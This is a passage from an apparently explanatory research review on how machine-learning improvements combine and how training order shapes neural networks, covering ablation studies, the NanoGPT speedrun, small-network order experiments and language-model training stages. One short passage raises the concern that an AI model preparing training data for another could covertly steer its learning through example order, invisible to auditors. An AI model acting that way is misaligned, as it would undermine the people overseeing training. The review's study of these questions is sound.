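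There are two good reasons to take the smaller shortfall seriously. The team fitted curves only for whole model families, so the single ablations must come from individual runs, which makes 2.7× the more like-for-like comparison. The team also fitted the curves only to data from 10¹⁶ arithmetic operations upward, but a modern Transformer reaches a loss of 5.3 at about 10¹⁵, so the 1.33× comes from extending the curves below the data.

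The smaller shortfall is also easier to attribute to measurement error. If each of the four single gains were about 7% too high, their product would be 31% too high, enough to account for the whole gap between 3.55× and 2.7×. Imperfect tuning could cause errors of that size, since a badly tuned older component makes its replacement look better. For example, Gundlach and colleagues measured a gain of 1.67× for the optimizer AdamW over a simpler method, but they cite other work that nearly closed this gap with the right settings. Their experiments are moderate evidence that the components interact and weak evidence about how much.

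### Removing parts and adding parts

Gundlach and colleagues explain the shortfall with an analogy. If a mechanic puts a Ford Model T engine in a modern car, the car may run far worse than a Model T did, because the engine doesn't fit the rest of the car. Someone who judged engine progress from this test would overestimate how much engines have improved. Repeating the test with the transmission and the brakes would count the same incompatibility each time, so multiplying the results would exaggerate how much better the modern car is than a complete Model T.

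When two upgrades make each other more useful, multiplying their individual gains gives a different total depending on whether engineers measure those gains by adding each upgrade or removing it. Suppose the upgrades improve an old system by 1.2× and 1.5× when each is added alone, and by 4× together. Multiplying the individual gains predicts 1.8×, which is far too low. If engineers instead remove one upgrade at a time from the finished system, removing the first leaves a gain of 1.5×, so it seems to be worth 4/1.5, or 2.67×. Removing the second leaves 1.2×, so it seems to be worth 4/1.2, or 3.33×. The product of these estimates is 8.9×, which is far too high.

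Upgrades that overlap produce the opposite errors. The earlier pair was worth 2× and 3× alone but 4× together, and removing them one at a time predicts a combined gain of only 2.67×.

The Transformer results resemble the pair worth 1.2× and 1.5×. Gundlach and colleagues estimated each single gain by removal, and multiplying those gains overestimates the total. This means that the components on balance help each other, so the interaction defined earlier is positive. The paper calls the combined gains "sub-multiplicative", which could be misread to mean that the improvements overlap and that returns diminish as they accumulate.

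The same figures give a rough prediction for an experiment that adds the four components one at a time to the Retro Transformer. If components interact only in pairs, each pair's interaction counts once in the joint log gain and twice in the sum of the log losses from removing each one. Twice the joint log gain minus that sum therefore equals the sum of the log gains from adding each component alone. If the joint gain is 1.33×, the separate additions multiply to 1.33²/3.55, or 0.5×, so on balance the newer components would make the old Transformer worse when added alone. If it is 2.7×, they multiply to about 2.1×, a little less than the joint gain. An engineer who tested each change alone in 2017 might therefore have been disappointed, but how much depends almost entirely on which of the two measurements is right.

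*Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (Sengupta, 2026) tested selected combinations of five changes to one small language model. Every combination used the same data and training budget and was run with two random seeds. The largest gains came from three changes: the Muon optimizer, a hybrid that includes Gated DeltaNet layers (which need less compute than standard attention), and mixture-of-experts layers. A mixture-of-experts model contains many sub-networks but sends each piece of text through only a few, so it can grow without a proportional increase in compute. Extra normalization also helped, while an attention gate added little on average.

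Sengupta found that the gains mostly combined, with small interactions that reappeared in repeated runs and so are unlikely to be due to chance. The repeated runs also revealed benefits that had looked like noise in a first statistical estimate. These results suggest that multiplying the gains is a reasonable first approximation for some sets of changes. They don't contradict Gundlach and colleagues, who tested different components. Several of the components Gundlach's team reverted sit close together inside each layer of the network, where misfits seem more likely.

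### Gains that grow with scale

At the small scale of the ablations, known improvements explain little of the 22,000×. Gundlach and colleagues combine their 7.9× with published estimates of about 2× for mixture-of-experts, 3× for better data and 1.6× for better ways of splitting text into pieces, which gives about 76×. (This calculation multiplies gains from separate studies, which their own ablations call into question, but no plausible correction would lift it to 22,000×.)

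To look for the rest, they trained Transformers with 1.6 million to 29 million parameters and LSTMs of similar sizes. For each family they fitted the curve

L − 1.9 = A × C^(−α),

where L is the loss, C is the compute, and 1.9 is an estimate of the loss that no model could avoid, because text is partly unpredictable. The exponent α describes how quickly the avoidable loss falls as compute rises. It was 0.093 for the modern Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. Ten times more compute therefore cuts the avoidable loss by about 19% in the Transformer and 14% in the LSTM.

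Because of that small difference, the algorithm and the amount of compute interact, and the gain from switching grows with compute. Let C be the LSTM's compute and C′ the compute that a Transformer needs for the same loss. Setting the two losses equal makes C′ proportional to C^(0.067/0.093), or C^0.72. The compute-equivalent gain C/C′ is then proportional to C^0.28, so it nearly doubles with every tenfold increase in C. The measured gains fit this pattern, rising from 7.9× at a loss of 5.3 to 29× at a loss of 4.4, which takes an LSTM about a hundred times as much compute. Extending the curves to the compute that developers used in 2017 gives a gain of about 77×.

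Gundlach and colleagues treat the four newer Transformer components as scale-invariant because the Retro Transformer's exponent of 0.089 is close to the modern Transformer's 0.093. By the same calculation, though, even that difference would roughly double the gain from these components between 10¹⁵ and 10²² operations. Rounding in the exponents means the factor could be anywhere from 1.7 to 2.5. A gain that looks constant within an experiment may therefore not be constant across the range that forecasters care about.

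Their other scale-dependent improvement changes how developers split compute between network size and training data. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues recommended spending most additional compute on size. With ten times more compute, they would make the network about 5.4 times larger and train it on 1.9 times more data. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues, who introduced the Chinchilla model, found that size and data should grow about equally, by roughly 3.2 times each for the same increase in compute.

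Gundlach and colleagues calculated how much extra compute the older rule requires if the newer one is correct. By their formula, it requires almost none at around 10¹⁹ operations, but 3.7 times as much compute as the newer rule at 1.3 × 10²² and about 18 times as much at 10²⁴. The error came partly from the small models in the original experiments, and the rule worked well at that scale but wasted compute at the larger scales where developers used it. The calculation assumes that developers followed the older rule and then the newer one, and Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders don't know which recipe was used for many models.

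At about 1.3 × 10²² operations, the compute of notable models in 2023, they estimate a total gain of 3,360× over the LSTM. The change to Transformers contributes 352×, the new split of compute between model size and data 3.7×, and everything else 2.6×. The first two account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. At 10¹⁶ operations, the total could be only about 20×, less than the 32× they attribute to ten years of better hardware.

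The 3,360× figure comes from extending curves from experiments of around 10¹⁷ operations across another five orders of magnitude, so small errors in the exponents matter. When the team varied the gap between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, while holding the predicted loss at 10¹⁶ operations fixed, the total ranged from 485× to 35,860×. When they instead held the coefficient A fixed, it ranged from 17× to 2.16 million×. This wider range is less informative because varying the gap this way also changes the predictions at scales where the team has data. But even the narrower range includes Ho and colleagues' 22,000×, so the extrapolation can neither confirm nor rule out that estimate. The finding that the two scale-dependent changes provide most of the measured progress is more robust, because it holds throughout both ranges.

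Later evidence suggests that scale matters even more than this breakdown implies. Gundlach and colleagues assign mixture-of-experts a constant gain of 2×. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies in which the gain over a dense network, which uses all its weights on every piece of text, grows with compute. One estimates a gain of 7× at 10²² operations and the other 20× at 10²⁰. The estimates disagree, since the larger gain appears at the smaller scale, but both are well above 2×.

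Some gains shrink with scale instead. Forethought also cites a study in which filtering the training data helps small runs but harms large ones, so with enough compute it is best not to filter at all. Forethought knows of no study that measures how post-training gains change with compute. It suspects that the gains from reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers depend strongly on scale, because a model has to solve some problems before training can reinforce its successes.

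### How the reference algorithm changes the growth rate

When the gain from a new algorithm depends on scale, the measured speed of progress depends on which older algorithm it is compared with. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a developer who trains a new mixture-of-experts Transformer every year, using the same algorithm but more compute each time. The models' compute-equivalent gain grows by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs but stays at 2× relative to dense Transformers.

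Suppose the first model's gain over an LSTM is 100× (an invented figure). Five years later it is about 1,150×, although nobody has improved the algorithm. The gain rises because an LSTM would waste more compute as the runs grew, so the rise doesn't show how much better next year's algorithm will be than this year's. Growth measured against dense Transformers is zero in this example because the gain from mixture-of-experts is held constant at 2×. If that gain grows with compute, as the studies that Forethought cites suggest, then this growth is positive too, even without any new idea.

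A forecaster who treats the 63% as a rate of invention and multiplies it by compute growth therefore counts some of the compute twice. The mistake would matter most in a forecast where hardware stops growing, because growth in the double-counted part of the gain would stop too.

### The speedrun as a second source

None of these experiments shows an order effect. Gundlach and colleagues trained every model from random weights, so their study shows only that improvements interact and that their effects depend on scale.

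The NanoGPT speedrun provides a detailed public history of improvements made in sequence. Contestants train a small language model of about 124 million parameters to a fixed loss as fast as they can on eight Nvidia H100 chips. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems, counted 77 records by 36 contributors between May 2024 and March 2026. Training time fell from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31× speedup. In *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark*, Zhao, Magka and colleagues (2025) reran the early record scripts on their own machines and got almost exactly the same times.

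The 31× speedup doesn't prove that improvements multiply. METR attributes 6.7× to ideas that contestants imported from elsewhere, 3.0× to ideas they adapted and 1.6× to ideas they invented. The product of these is about 32×, but it would match the total however strongly the changes interacted, because each record's gain is its speedup over the previous record. Multiplying all the gains cancels every intermediate time and leaves the first time divided by the last. Testing for interaction requires measuring the same change on two different versions of the system.

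Muon, which originated in the speedrun, allows a rough test of this kind. According to the record table of *modded-nanogpt*, the contest's code repository, Muon cut the record time from 31.4 minutes to 24.9 in October 2024, a gain of 1.26×. For *modded-nanoGPT-remixed* (2025), Rupesh Srivastava rearranged the contest's ingredients to build a more modern standard Transformer and trained it with each optimizer. Training took 10 minutes 15 seconds with Adam and 6 minutes 7 seconds with Muon, a gain of 1.68×. The difference between the two gains on the base-2 scale is an interaction of about +0.41, so Muon and the newer architecture seem to increase each other's benefit.

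Part of that difference probably has other causes. Contestants improved Muon itself a week after introducing it, which brought the time down to 22.3 minutes. Counting that improvement as part of Muon raises its early gain to 1.41× and lowers the interaction to about +0.25. Besides the optimizer, Srivastava's two models also differ in two design choices that he could not quickly tune away. He argues that changing only one component gives an incomplete comparison, since the best design for one optimizer may not be the best for another.

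Other speedrun evidence suggests that small changes can keep most of their individual benefit when combined. A record-holder's post, *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* (2025), estimates the separate effects of 16 changes to an already heavily optimized system. The estimated savings add up to 28 seconds, while the actual running time fell by about 35. The estimates are rough, and many come from versions that already included some of the other changes, but there is no sign of a large overlap.

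In a similar case, Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, let an AI agent run 700 experiments on a small language model over two days, and it found 20 changes that improved training. Kahn (2026) reports in *'The Karpathy Loop'* that applying all 20 to a larger model made training 11% faster, so the combination still worked at a larger size. But that averages only about half a percent per change, and Kahn gives no separate gains on the larger model to compare with the total. Some of the 20 could have had no effect there, or even done harm, without anyone noticing.

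Improvements transfer less reliably between systems whose designs differ more. Karpathy built much of nanochat, his small training project, from speedrun ideas. In *Beating GPT-2 for <<$100* he reports that some speedrun ideas did not work in nanochat, and that some nanochat ideas also seem not to work in the speedrun. He also found that settings tuned on small models did not carry over to larger ones.

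*Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, a post by one of Gundlach's team, uses the speedrun to check the team's ablation study. With model size and data fixed, efficiency grew by about 1.6× a year. Gains were similar in models of 124 million and 1.5 billion parameters, and slightly larger in the smaller ones, which supports the claim that most algorithmic changes depend little on scale. But for 2019 to 2023, the ablation study predicts a total gain of 2.85×, while the rate inferred from the speedrun implies 6.77×. The author suspects that contestants over-optimized for this one benchmark and that the ablation study missed some innovations. Missing innovations would weaken the study's conclusion that small improvements contribute little.

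The speedrun also shows how a component can go from helpful to harmful. Over two weeks in 2026, the company Prime Intellect had two AI coding agents, Codex and Claude Code, work on a version of the contest where the goal is to use as few training steps as possible by changing only the optimizer and related settings. According to the company's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), the agents made about 10,000 runs, and Claude Code reached 2,930 steps against a human record of 2,990. Near the end, Claude Code tried removing each component of its best system in turn. Some were making the system worse, and removing them saved about 20 steps.

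The agent had presumably added those components because they seemed to help at the time. If they did help, later changes reversed their effect, as in the sign epistasis of the β-lactamase experiments. Other explanations are possible, because a lucky run could have made a useless component look good, and the agent also retuned some settings while removing components. Prime Intellect observed that both agents tended to keep adding components, rarely tried removing any, and had a poor understanding of how components interact. A system built this way can accumulate components that only its earlier versions needed.

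Rejected ideas are harder to study because, as METR points out, the speedrun's history contains only successes. It doesn't show which ideas failed on an early version but would have worked on a later one. Prime Intellect's logs contain at least one candidate, an optimizer called SOAP. The agents dropped it in the first round, but the company doubts that they tested it fairly, because they did not always retune the learning rate before judging a new optimizer. In the last round, both agents' best systems used SOAP for part of the network, so the early rejection caused only a delay. But the agents could read other people's entries throughout, and Prime Intellect found that they needed new human records to keep improving. When it required them to rely on novel ideas, they made no progress.

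## Experiments on training order in small networks

Training a neural network on a new task overwrites much of what it learned from the previous one, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. This complicates the obvious test of whether order matters, which is to train one copy of a network on task A and then B, train another on B and then A, and compare the two. The first copy ends up better at B and the second better at A, so the comparison mostly shows which task came last. Some further training on the older data might remove the difference.

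To deal with this problem, both networks finish by training on a third dataset, C, which covers both tasks. They see the same examples in the same order, so any difference that remains can't come from the last task.

### Reversed histories with a shared ending

Mutlu (2026), in *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence*, ran this experiment on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. It used 20 pairs of small convolutional networks, a design suited to images, each with two convolutional layers and one hidden layer of 128 units. The two networks in each pair started from identical weights. One trained for ten epochs (passes through the data) on the digits 0 to 4 and then for ten on 5 to 9, while the other did the reverse. Mutlu then cleared the optimizer's stored state and trained both for 10,000 updates on the same 50,000 images, with 5,000 of each digit.

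A pair counted as matched once both networks reached 97% accuracy and were within 0.2 percentage points of each other. Sixteen of the 20 pairs met both conditions.

To see whether matched twins also worked the same way inside, Mutlu used centered kernel alignment (CKA). The calculation feeds the same images to both networks and records the activity of one layer in each as matrices X and Y, with a row for every image and a column for every unit. After subtracting each column's mean,

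CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. CKA is 1 if the two layers arrange the images in the same way and 0 if the arrangements are unrelated. Shuffling the units within a layer doesn't change it, which matters because two networks can do the same computation with their units in different places. The history score is

H = 1 − (CKA of the second convolutional layer + CKA of the hidden layer) / 2,

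so twins with identical arrangements score 0.

The matched pairs had a mean score of 0.139, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.127 to 0.153, and gave different answers for 3.06% of images. That is a lot of disagreement for networks this accurate, because two classifiers can disagree only where at least one is wrong. After 10,000 shared updates, the average error rates were 1.40% and 1.52%, so the twins could disagree on at most 2.91% of images, and they disagreed on 2.74%. If Mutlu measured accuracy and disagreement on the same images, the twins made almost entirely different mistakes.

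| Experiment | Pairs | Shared updates | History score | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main experiment | 20 | 10,000 | 0.153 | 2.74% |
| Longer shared phase | 5 | 50,000 | 0.190 | 2.93% |
| Rotated digits | 5 | 10,000 | 0.165 | 2.44% |
| ReLU, lower learning rate | 5 | 50,000 | 0.155 | 2.56% |
| LeakyReLU, lower learning rate | 5 | 50,000 | 0.115 | 1.44% |

Five times as much shared training did not bring the twins closer together. In the five pairs that Mutlu trained for longer, the score rose from 0.153 after 10,000 updates to 0.190 after 50,000. The rise was not statistically significant (p = 0.060 on one test and 0.125 on another), so Mutlu doesn't claim that the score keeps growing. Persistence, as defined earlier, was therefore about 1.2 for the internal arrangement over this stretch of training, even though the twins' accuracy differed by only 0.18 percentage points by the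 end.

The main weakness is that Mutlu reports no baseline pairs of networks trained on the digits in the same order but with the images shuffled differently. The networks in each pair differed only in their training history, so that history did cause the difference between them. But a different shuffle alone might have caused an equally large difference. In that case, 0.139 would measure how sensitive these networks are to any early disturbance, not an effect specific to task order.

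In Mutlu's main experiment, the early phases contained different digits, so the effect might have come from training on separate sets of labels. To test this, Mutlu repeated the experiment with all ten digits in both phases, upright in one and rotated 90 degrees in the other. All five pairs matched in accuracy, and the score was about as high as in the main experiment.

Another control tested whether one twin had simply learned less. Mutlu froze the networks and trained a new linear classifier on each one's hidden layer. With 500 labeled examples per digit, the classifiers' accuracies were equivalent within a margin of half a percentage point. With 50 examples per digit, the classifiers for networks that had started on the low digits were 0.58 points more accurate (p = 0.027). One such p-value among the four sample sizes tested is weak evidence, although the difference remained when Mutlu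 retrained the classifiers from new starting weights.

The last control replaced the ReLU activation function with LeakyReLU. ReLU outputs zero for any negative input, so a unit whose inputs are always negative stops learning, while LeakyReLU lets a small signal through. The change lowered the score in all five pairs, by 0.040 on average, which suggests that stuck units help to preserve history. Five pairs are too few to settle this, though. The two tests gave p = 0.097 and p = 0.0625, and the second test can't produce a lower value with five pairs. Mutlu had also reduced the learning rate from 0.05 to 0.04 to keep LeakyReLU stable. The ReLU networks scored 0.190 at the higher rate and 0.155 at the lower one, so this minor change went with a drop almost as large as the one from LeakyReLU.

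### Where a network keeps its history

Sevetlidis and Pavlidis trace the influence of past training to several sources, which last for different lengths of time. Optimizer state usually fades fastest. If the optimizer keeps a fraction β of its running average at each step, the influence of an old gradient halves every log(0.5)/log(β) steps. That is about 7 steps for β = 0.9 and 693 steps for β = 0.999, the usual setting for Adam's average of squared gradients.

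Data sampling, which includes how developers shuffle examples, whether they move from easy ones to hard ones, and how often they replay old ones, works over whole epochs. The parameter path, the route the weights took, has no fixed lifetime. Nobody can reset it separately, because the only record of it is in the weights.

Sevetlidis and Pavlidis criticize published experiments for often changing several of these sources at once. They propose saving the complete training state, making two copies, changing a single source in one copy, and then training both on the same data. Mutlu's experiment comes close to this design. The reset removed the optimizer state, and the shared phase used identical batches, so the difference between the twins 50,000 updates later was in their weights. In the experiment by Takahashi and colleagues, by contrast, most of the difference was in Adam's stored averages.

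A network with two weights shows how history can stay in the weights without affecting the output. Suppose the network multiplies its input by a and then by b. Only the product ab affects what it does, so a network with weights (1, 1) behaves exactly like one with weights (4, 0.25). Let L′ be the derivative of the loss with respect to the product. Under gradient descent with very small steps, a changes at the rate −L′b and b at the rate −L′a, so the product changes at the rate

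−L′ (a² + b²).

The sum a² + b² is 2 for the first network and about 16 for the second, so the second starts learning the same new task eight times as fast. The two networks give the same output for every input, so no test of their current behavior could have revealed this difference.

The same equations show when earlier training has no lasting effect. a² − b² stays constant because its two terms grow or shrink by the same amount. If the network trains on A, then B, then A again, the product returns to its old value, and so do both weights. *Learning Reveals Invisible Structure in Low-Rank RNNs* (Ger and Barak, 2026) proves a similar result for simple linear recurrent networks, which feed their activity back into themselves. a² − b² does not stay constant if the labels are noisy or the network is trained with Adam.

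Ger and Barak simulated ten pairs of nonlinear twin networks that began on different tasks and then learned the same final task. A simple classifier could use the quantities that did not affect the output to tell which task each network had started with. When it used the quantities that did affect the output, it did no better than chance once the researchers added a little noise.

Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Lost but not erased*, show that such hidden differences can change how a network learns a realistic task. To imitate children who are adopted abroad and lose their first language, they trained speech recognition models with 109 million parameters on German, for example, and then switched abruptly to French. After the switch, the models' performance in German fell almost to the level of guessing from the text alone. They reached 93.6% accuracy in French, compared with 93.7%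 for models trained only on French.

But they relearned German faster, reaching 70% accuracy in 14.3% fewer updates than the French-only models. Some of that could have come from having learned any two languages, so the team also tested models that had started with English. The German starters still needed 12.8% fewer updates than these models. The team then swapped layers between the German starters and the French-only models. The advantage shrank most when they swapped the earliest layers, which process raw sound.

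This experiment also has the baseline that Mutlu's lacks. Plantinga and colleagues measured how similar two models are when they learn the same language from different random starts, and when they learn different languages. On German speech, the early layers of models that started on German remained closer to those of German models than a French-only model's were, by about 8% of the distance between the two baselines. For models that started on English, the figure was about 6%. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so much of the effect may reflect what German and English have in common. The relearning test is better evidence that German itself had a lasting effect.

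### Data order as a learning signal

LeDoux varied the order of individual examples instead of swapping whole tasks. The task was addition modulo 9,973, which is like adding hours on a 9,973-hour clock. A two-layer Transformer trained on 300,000 of the roughly 100 million possible sums, or 0.3%. Every run used the same sums and starting weights.

When LeDoux reshuffled the training sums every epoch, as is usual, the model memorized them but got only 0.30% of new sums right after 5,000 epochs. When LeDoux shuffled the sums once and then repeated that order, the model reached 99.5% by epoch 659. With an order that stepped through the numbers in strides of 99, it reached that accuracy by epoch 487. With the sums sorted by their answers, it did no better than chance.

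The stride order was also recognizable in how the model represented numbers. The model used combinations of waves, and the first frequency to dominate was 101, which is 9,973 divided by 99, rounded. No single training example contains that number. It emerged in all six runs with different random seeds, including one that stalled at 20–25% accuracy.

LeDoux also estimated how much of each epoch's gradient depends on training order by comparing it with the average of three reshuffled epochs from the same weights. The order-dependent part made up 83% to 89% of the gradient in all four conditions. A large share doesn't show that the order carries useful information, since the share was highest for the sorted order, from which the model learned nothing. It was also 87% under ordinary shuffling, where the effects of order mostly cancel out, while in the two successful runs they could build up.

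Several features of the experiment limit how far the result generalizes. Repeating an order keeps the same examples together in the same batches, so LeDoux could not separate the effect of order from the effect of grouping. Any fixed order of numbers on a clock contains waves that help with clock arithmetic, but the same may not be true of photographs or text. LeDoux also ran the reshuffled condition with only one seed. The effect was much smaller with more data. On addition modulo 97, with about a quarter of all sums available for training, training in a repeated random order took 9% to 32% fewer epochs than reshuffling, depending on the strength of weight decay (a rule that pulls weights toward zero).

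LeDoux is still concerned about settings where one AI model prepares training data for another. The first model could influence what the second learns by controlling the order of the examples, and an auditor who checked the examples one by one would find nothing wrong.

### Whether early training limits later learning

The idea that a bad start can do permanent damage came into deep learning from biology. Kittens that cannot see through one eye early in life may never develop normal vision in it. Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017), in *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, looked for a similar effect in image classifiers. They trained networks on blurred photographs, then on sharp ones for another 160 epochs. If the blur lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 epochs, the final error was up to three times that of a network trained only on sharp images. A temporary blur did the most harm around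 epoch 30, when networks normally improve fastest, and did little harm later.

The kind of disturbance also mattered. Networks recovered fully from upside-down images and from scrambled labels, and even pure noise was less harmful than blur. Achille and colleagues suggest that blur did more harm because a network learns from it that photographs contain no fine detail, whereas it learns nothing about photographs from noise.

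Much of this damage now looks avoidable. Developers usually lower the learning rate during training, so a network that gets sharp images late can learn less from them. Pawlak (2025), in *On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods in Neural Networks*, replicated the effect with a learning rate that fell by 3% per epoch. After 140 epochs of bad images, the rate was about 1.4% of its initial value. Resetting it to the initial value closed most of the gap.

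Achille and colleagues also found critical periods when they kept the learning rate constant, so the learning rate is not the whole explanation. *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* (2023) reports critical periods in networks simple enough to analyze mathematically, where they depend on the number of layers and the structure of the data. Pawlak also found damage that is harder to notice, because a network trained with only some classes of image corrupted later confused those classes with others even when its overall accuracy was high. Raising the learning rate helped less in this case.

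A related problem affects developers who continue training an existing network when new data arrive, a practice known as warm-starting, to save computation. *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training* (2019) reports that networks trained on half of a dataset and then on all of it did worse on new examples than networks trained on the full dataset from the start. Warm-starting did not significantly harm logistic regression, a simpler method with a convex loss. This fits the earlier argument that the result of training on a convex problem tends not to depend on earlier training.

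On standard image tests, this problem is largely solved. Pawlak's reset eliminated the gap. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) also closed it by raising the learning rate again, but warns that high rates can make training unstable, especially in reinforcement learning. Another remedy is to reset some weights or move them partway back toward random values. In *Recovering Plasticity of Neural Networks via Soft Weight Rescaling* (2025), such methods sometimes beat training from scratch in a large network but gave only marginal improvements in smaller ones.

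Loss of plasticity is more serious for a system that developers keep modifying. A network that trains on a long series of tasks can gradually lose the ability to learn new ones. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), Dohare and colleagues found in 2024 that standard networks lose this ability completely within a few million updates. The survey lists three mechanisms: units that stop responding, weights that grow too large, and internal features that become redundant. One remedy is to continually replace the least useful units with fresh ones.

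*FIRE* (2026), which proposes another way to reset weights, points out that linear networks don't lose plasticity. They do have critical periods, so the two effects can't have exactly the same cause. Loss of plasticity also may not depend on the order of training. If it depends only on how much a network has trained, two identical networks given the same training in opposite orders would lose it equally, and the number of updates would predict the loss as well as the full training history.

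### Different routes to similar solutions

Other findings suggest that networks with different histories end up in much the same place. According to Mutlu, two teams showed in 2018 that solutions that look separate can often be joined by a path through weight space where the loss stays low. The earlier example of two valleys separated by a ridge is therefore a poor picture of many real networks, whose millions of weights often allow a way around the ridge.

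Solutions joined by such a path can still differ. In the two-weight network, every pair of weights with ab = 1 has the same loss, so a smooth path of equal loss leads from (1, 1) to (4, 0.25). But the networks at its ends learn at speeds that differ eightfold. Sevetlidis and Pavlidis recommend checking how a network's predictions change along the path, since a sudden change would show that the solutions work differently even though the loss stays low.

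More direct evidence of convergence comes from work on grokking, in which a network memorizes its training examples and only much later starts to get new ones right. In *Grokking vs. Learning*, Manning-Coe, Gliozzi and colleagues (2025) compared networks that grokked with networks that improved steadily on the same data. They produced grokking by making the initial weights larger. Both kinds of network learned to calculate a magnet's energy when trained to classify simulated snapshots of the magnet as ordered or disordered. When trained on addition modulo 113, both learned to represent numbers as waves.

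The networks differed in how efficiently they stored these features. Manning-Coe and colleagues deleted the smallest weights and measured how well the networks still worked. On the addition task, some of the steadily trained networks could lose far more weights than any that had grokked. In the most extreme case, removing 95% of the weights reduced accuracy by 5%. But this advantage disappeared when the team increased the batch size from 64 to 200, and there was no clear pattern on the magnet task. In *Same features, different encodings*, Manning-Coe, Gliozzi and Stapleton add a third case study on MNIST, where the features were again the same. They report that efficiency can differ by up to a factor of ten.

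This paper describes its results as path dependence, but its networks differed in their starting weights, not in the order of their data. The experiments show that networks with different starting weights can learn the same features, but not whether networks trained on two tasks in opposite orders would too. LeDoux's successful runs are a closer test, and their result was mixed. Both models solved the addition task with waves, but they used different sets of frequencies.

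### From small networks to large ones

Small networks are useful because researchers can repeat a full training history many times and change one thing in it. Mutlu could train 20 pairs of twin networks, and Plantinga and colleagues could swap groups of layers between models to find which group mattered most for relearning. Doing the same with a leading language model would mean paying for pretraining repeatedly.

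It is much less clear how these effects change with network size. Achille and colleagues found that adding layers made critical periods more severe, and if that trend continues, large models would be more affected. LeDoux's effect weakened as data became more plentiful, so large models, which are usually trained on more data, might be less prone to it. The remedies for warm-starting worked differently in large and small networks, so a fix that looks reliable at one size may fail at another.

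MNIST is also poorly suited to showing differences in behavior, because two networks that are both above 98% accuracy give nearly the same answers. The most concrete behavioral effect in these experiments is the 14% saving when speech models relearned German, and it appeared only because the researchers gave the models something new to learn.

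## Language models: can later training replace or undo earlier training?

Repeating pretraining is expensive, so researchers who study large language models usually place one kind of data at different stages and check whether later training makes up for what was missing earlier.

After pretraining, developers usually apply supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to imitate example answers. They may then use direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains it to favor the better answer in each pair, or reinforcement learning (RL), which trains it on scores given to its own answers. If these stages were independent upgrades, each would give the same benefit wherever it came in the sequence.

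### Reasoning data in pretraining or only in fine-tuning

In *Front-Loading Reasoning* (2025), Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues at Nvidia trained four 8-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on a trillion tokens (pieces of text). One model had no dedicated reasoning data in pretraining. For the other three, a fifth of the text was questions with worked answers, mostly in mathematics, code and science. One of the three used a small, high-quality collection of these, another used a large and varied collection, and the third used both. The team then fine-tuned all four models on the small collection.

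| Reasoning data in pretraining | Average score after pretraining | Average score after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.7 | 29.9 |
| Small, high-quality | 55.0 | 37.3 |
| Large, varied | 64.1 | 46.7 |
| Both | 64.1 | 51.0 |

The tests after fine-tuning were harder, so only scores within a column are comparable. Doubling the fine-tuning data for the first model raised its score to 34.0, still below the weakest of the other three. (The paper puts this model's score before the doubling at 26.6, but that figure appears to average over several fine-tuning collections.)

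The team then applied RL to the first and last models in the table, which reached 37.9 and 56.7. Akter and colleagues say the lead from early reasoning data widened at every stage, but their averages cover different tests at different stages. When the averages are reweighted to cover the same eight tests, the gap is about 20.8 points after fine-tuning and 18.7 after RL, so the lead lasted but did not grow. Persistence over this stage was about 0.9.

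The experiment shows that an ordinary amount of fine-tuning can't replace reasoning data in pretraining. It doesn't show that the same data is more useful early in training, because the amounts were very different. Pretraining included 200 billion tokens of reasoning data, and doubling the fine-tuning set of 4.8 million examples added far fewer.

The last two rows of the table are more relevant to path dependence. Those models had the same average score after pretraining, but were 4.3 points apart after identical fine-tuning. Their pretraining recipes differed, and the model that gained more had already trained on the collection used for fine-tuning. A list of each model's pretraining data would have shown this difference, which their equal scores did not.

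Other studies find that fine-tuning or RL alone is a poor substitute for earlier training. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found that, with total compute held fixed, combining RL with "mid-training", an extra stage between pretraining and RL, did 10.8% better than RL alone on hard problems unlike those in the training data. According to *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026), developers who save specialized data for fine-tuning need a larger model to match one pretrained with it, although mixing in too much of it early can cause overfitting.

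### Safety data early, late and last

In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) directly tested whether two language models with nearly equal scores can respond differently to the same training. They made six copies of OLMo-2-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, after it had been pretrained on 49 billion tokens. They then trained each copy on 500 million more tokens from a different source. One source was ordinary web text, and another was safety text, which contained harmful requests, unsafe draft replies and critiques of those replies. Finally, all six copies went through identical supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and direct preference optimization (DPO).

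After SFT, the web and safety models were within about a point of each other on refusing harmful requests, following instructions and general ability. DPO then trained both models to be helpful, which as a side effect lowered the web model's refusal rate by 32.2 percentage points and the safety model's by 24.0.

RL on an arithmetic task had the same side effect. Both models learned to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers about equally well, reaching 59.4% and 58.7% accuracy. But the web model's refusal rate fell by 16.9 points, while the safety model's fell by 6.1.

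Lu and colleagues also tested the effect of training order, which most studies of language models do not. They gave two copies of a model the same safety text and the same web text in opposite orders, followed by identical SFT and DPO. Across three tests, refusal fell by an average of 20.9 points when the safety text came last and 35.9 points when it came first. Order clearly mattered, but the result is also evidence against early lock-in, because 500 million tokens of later web text removed most of the protection.

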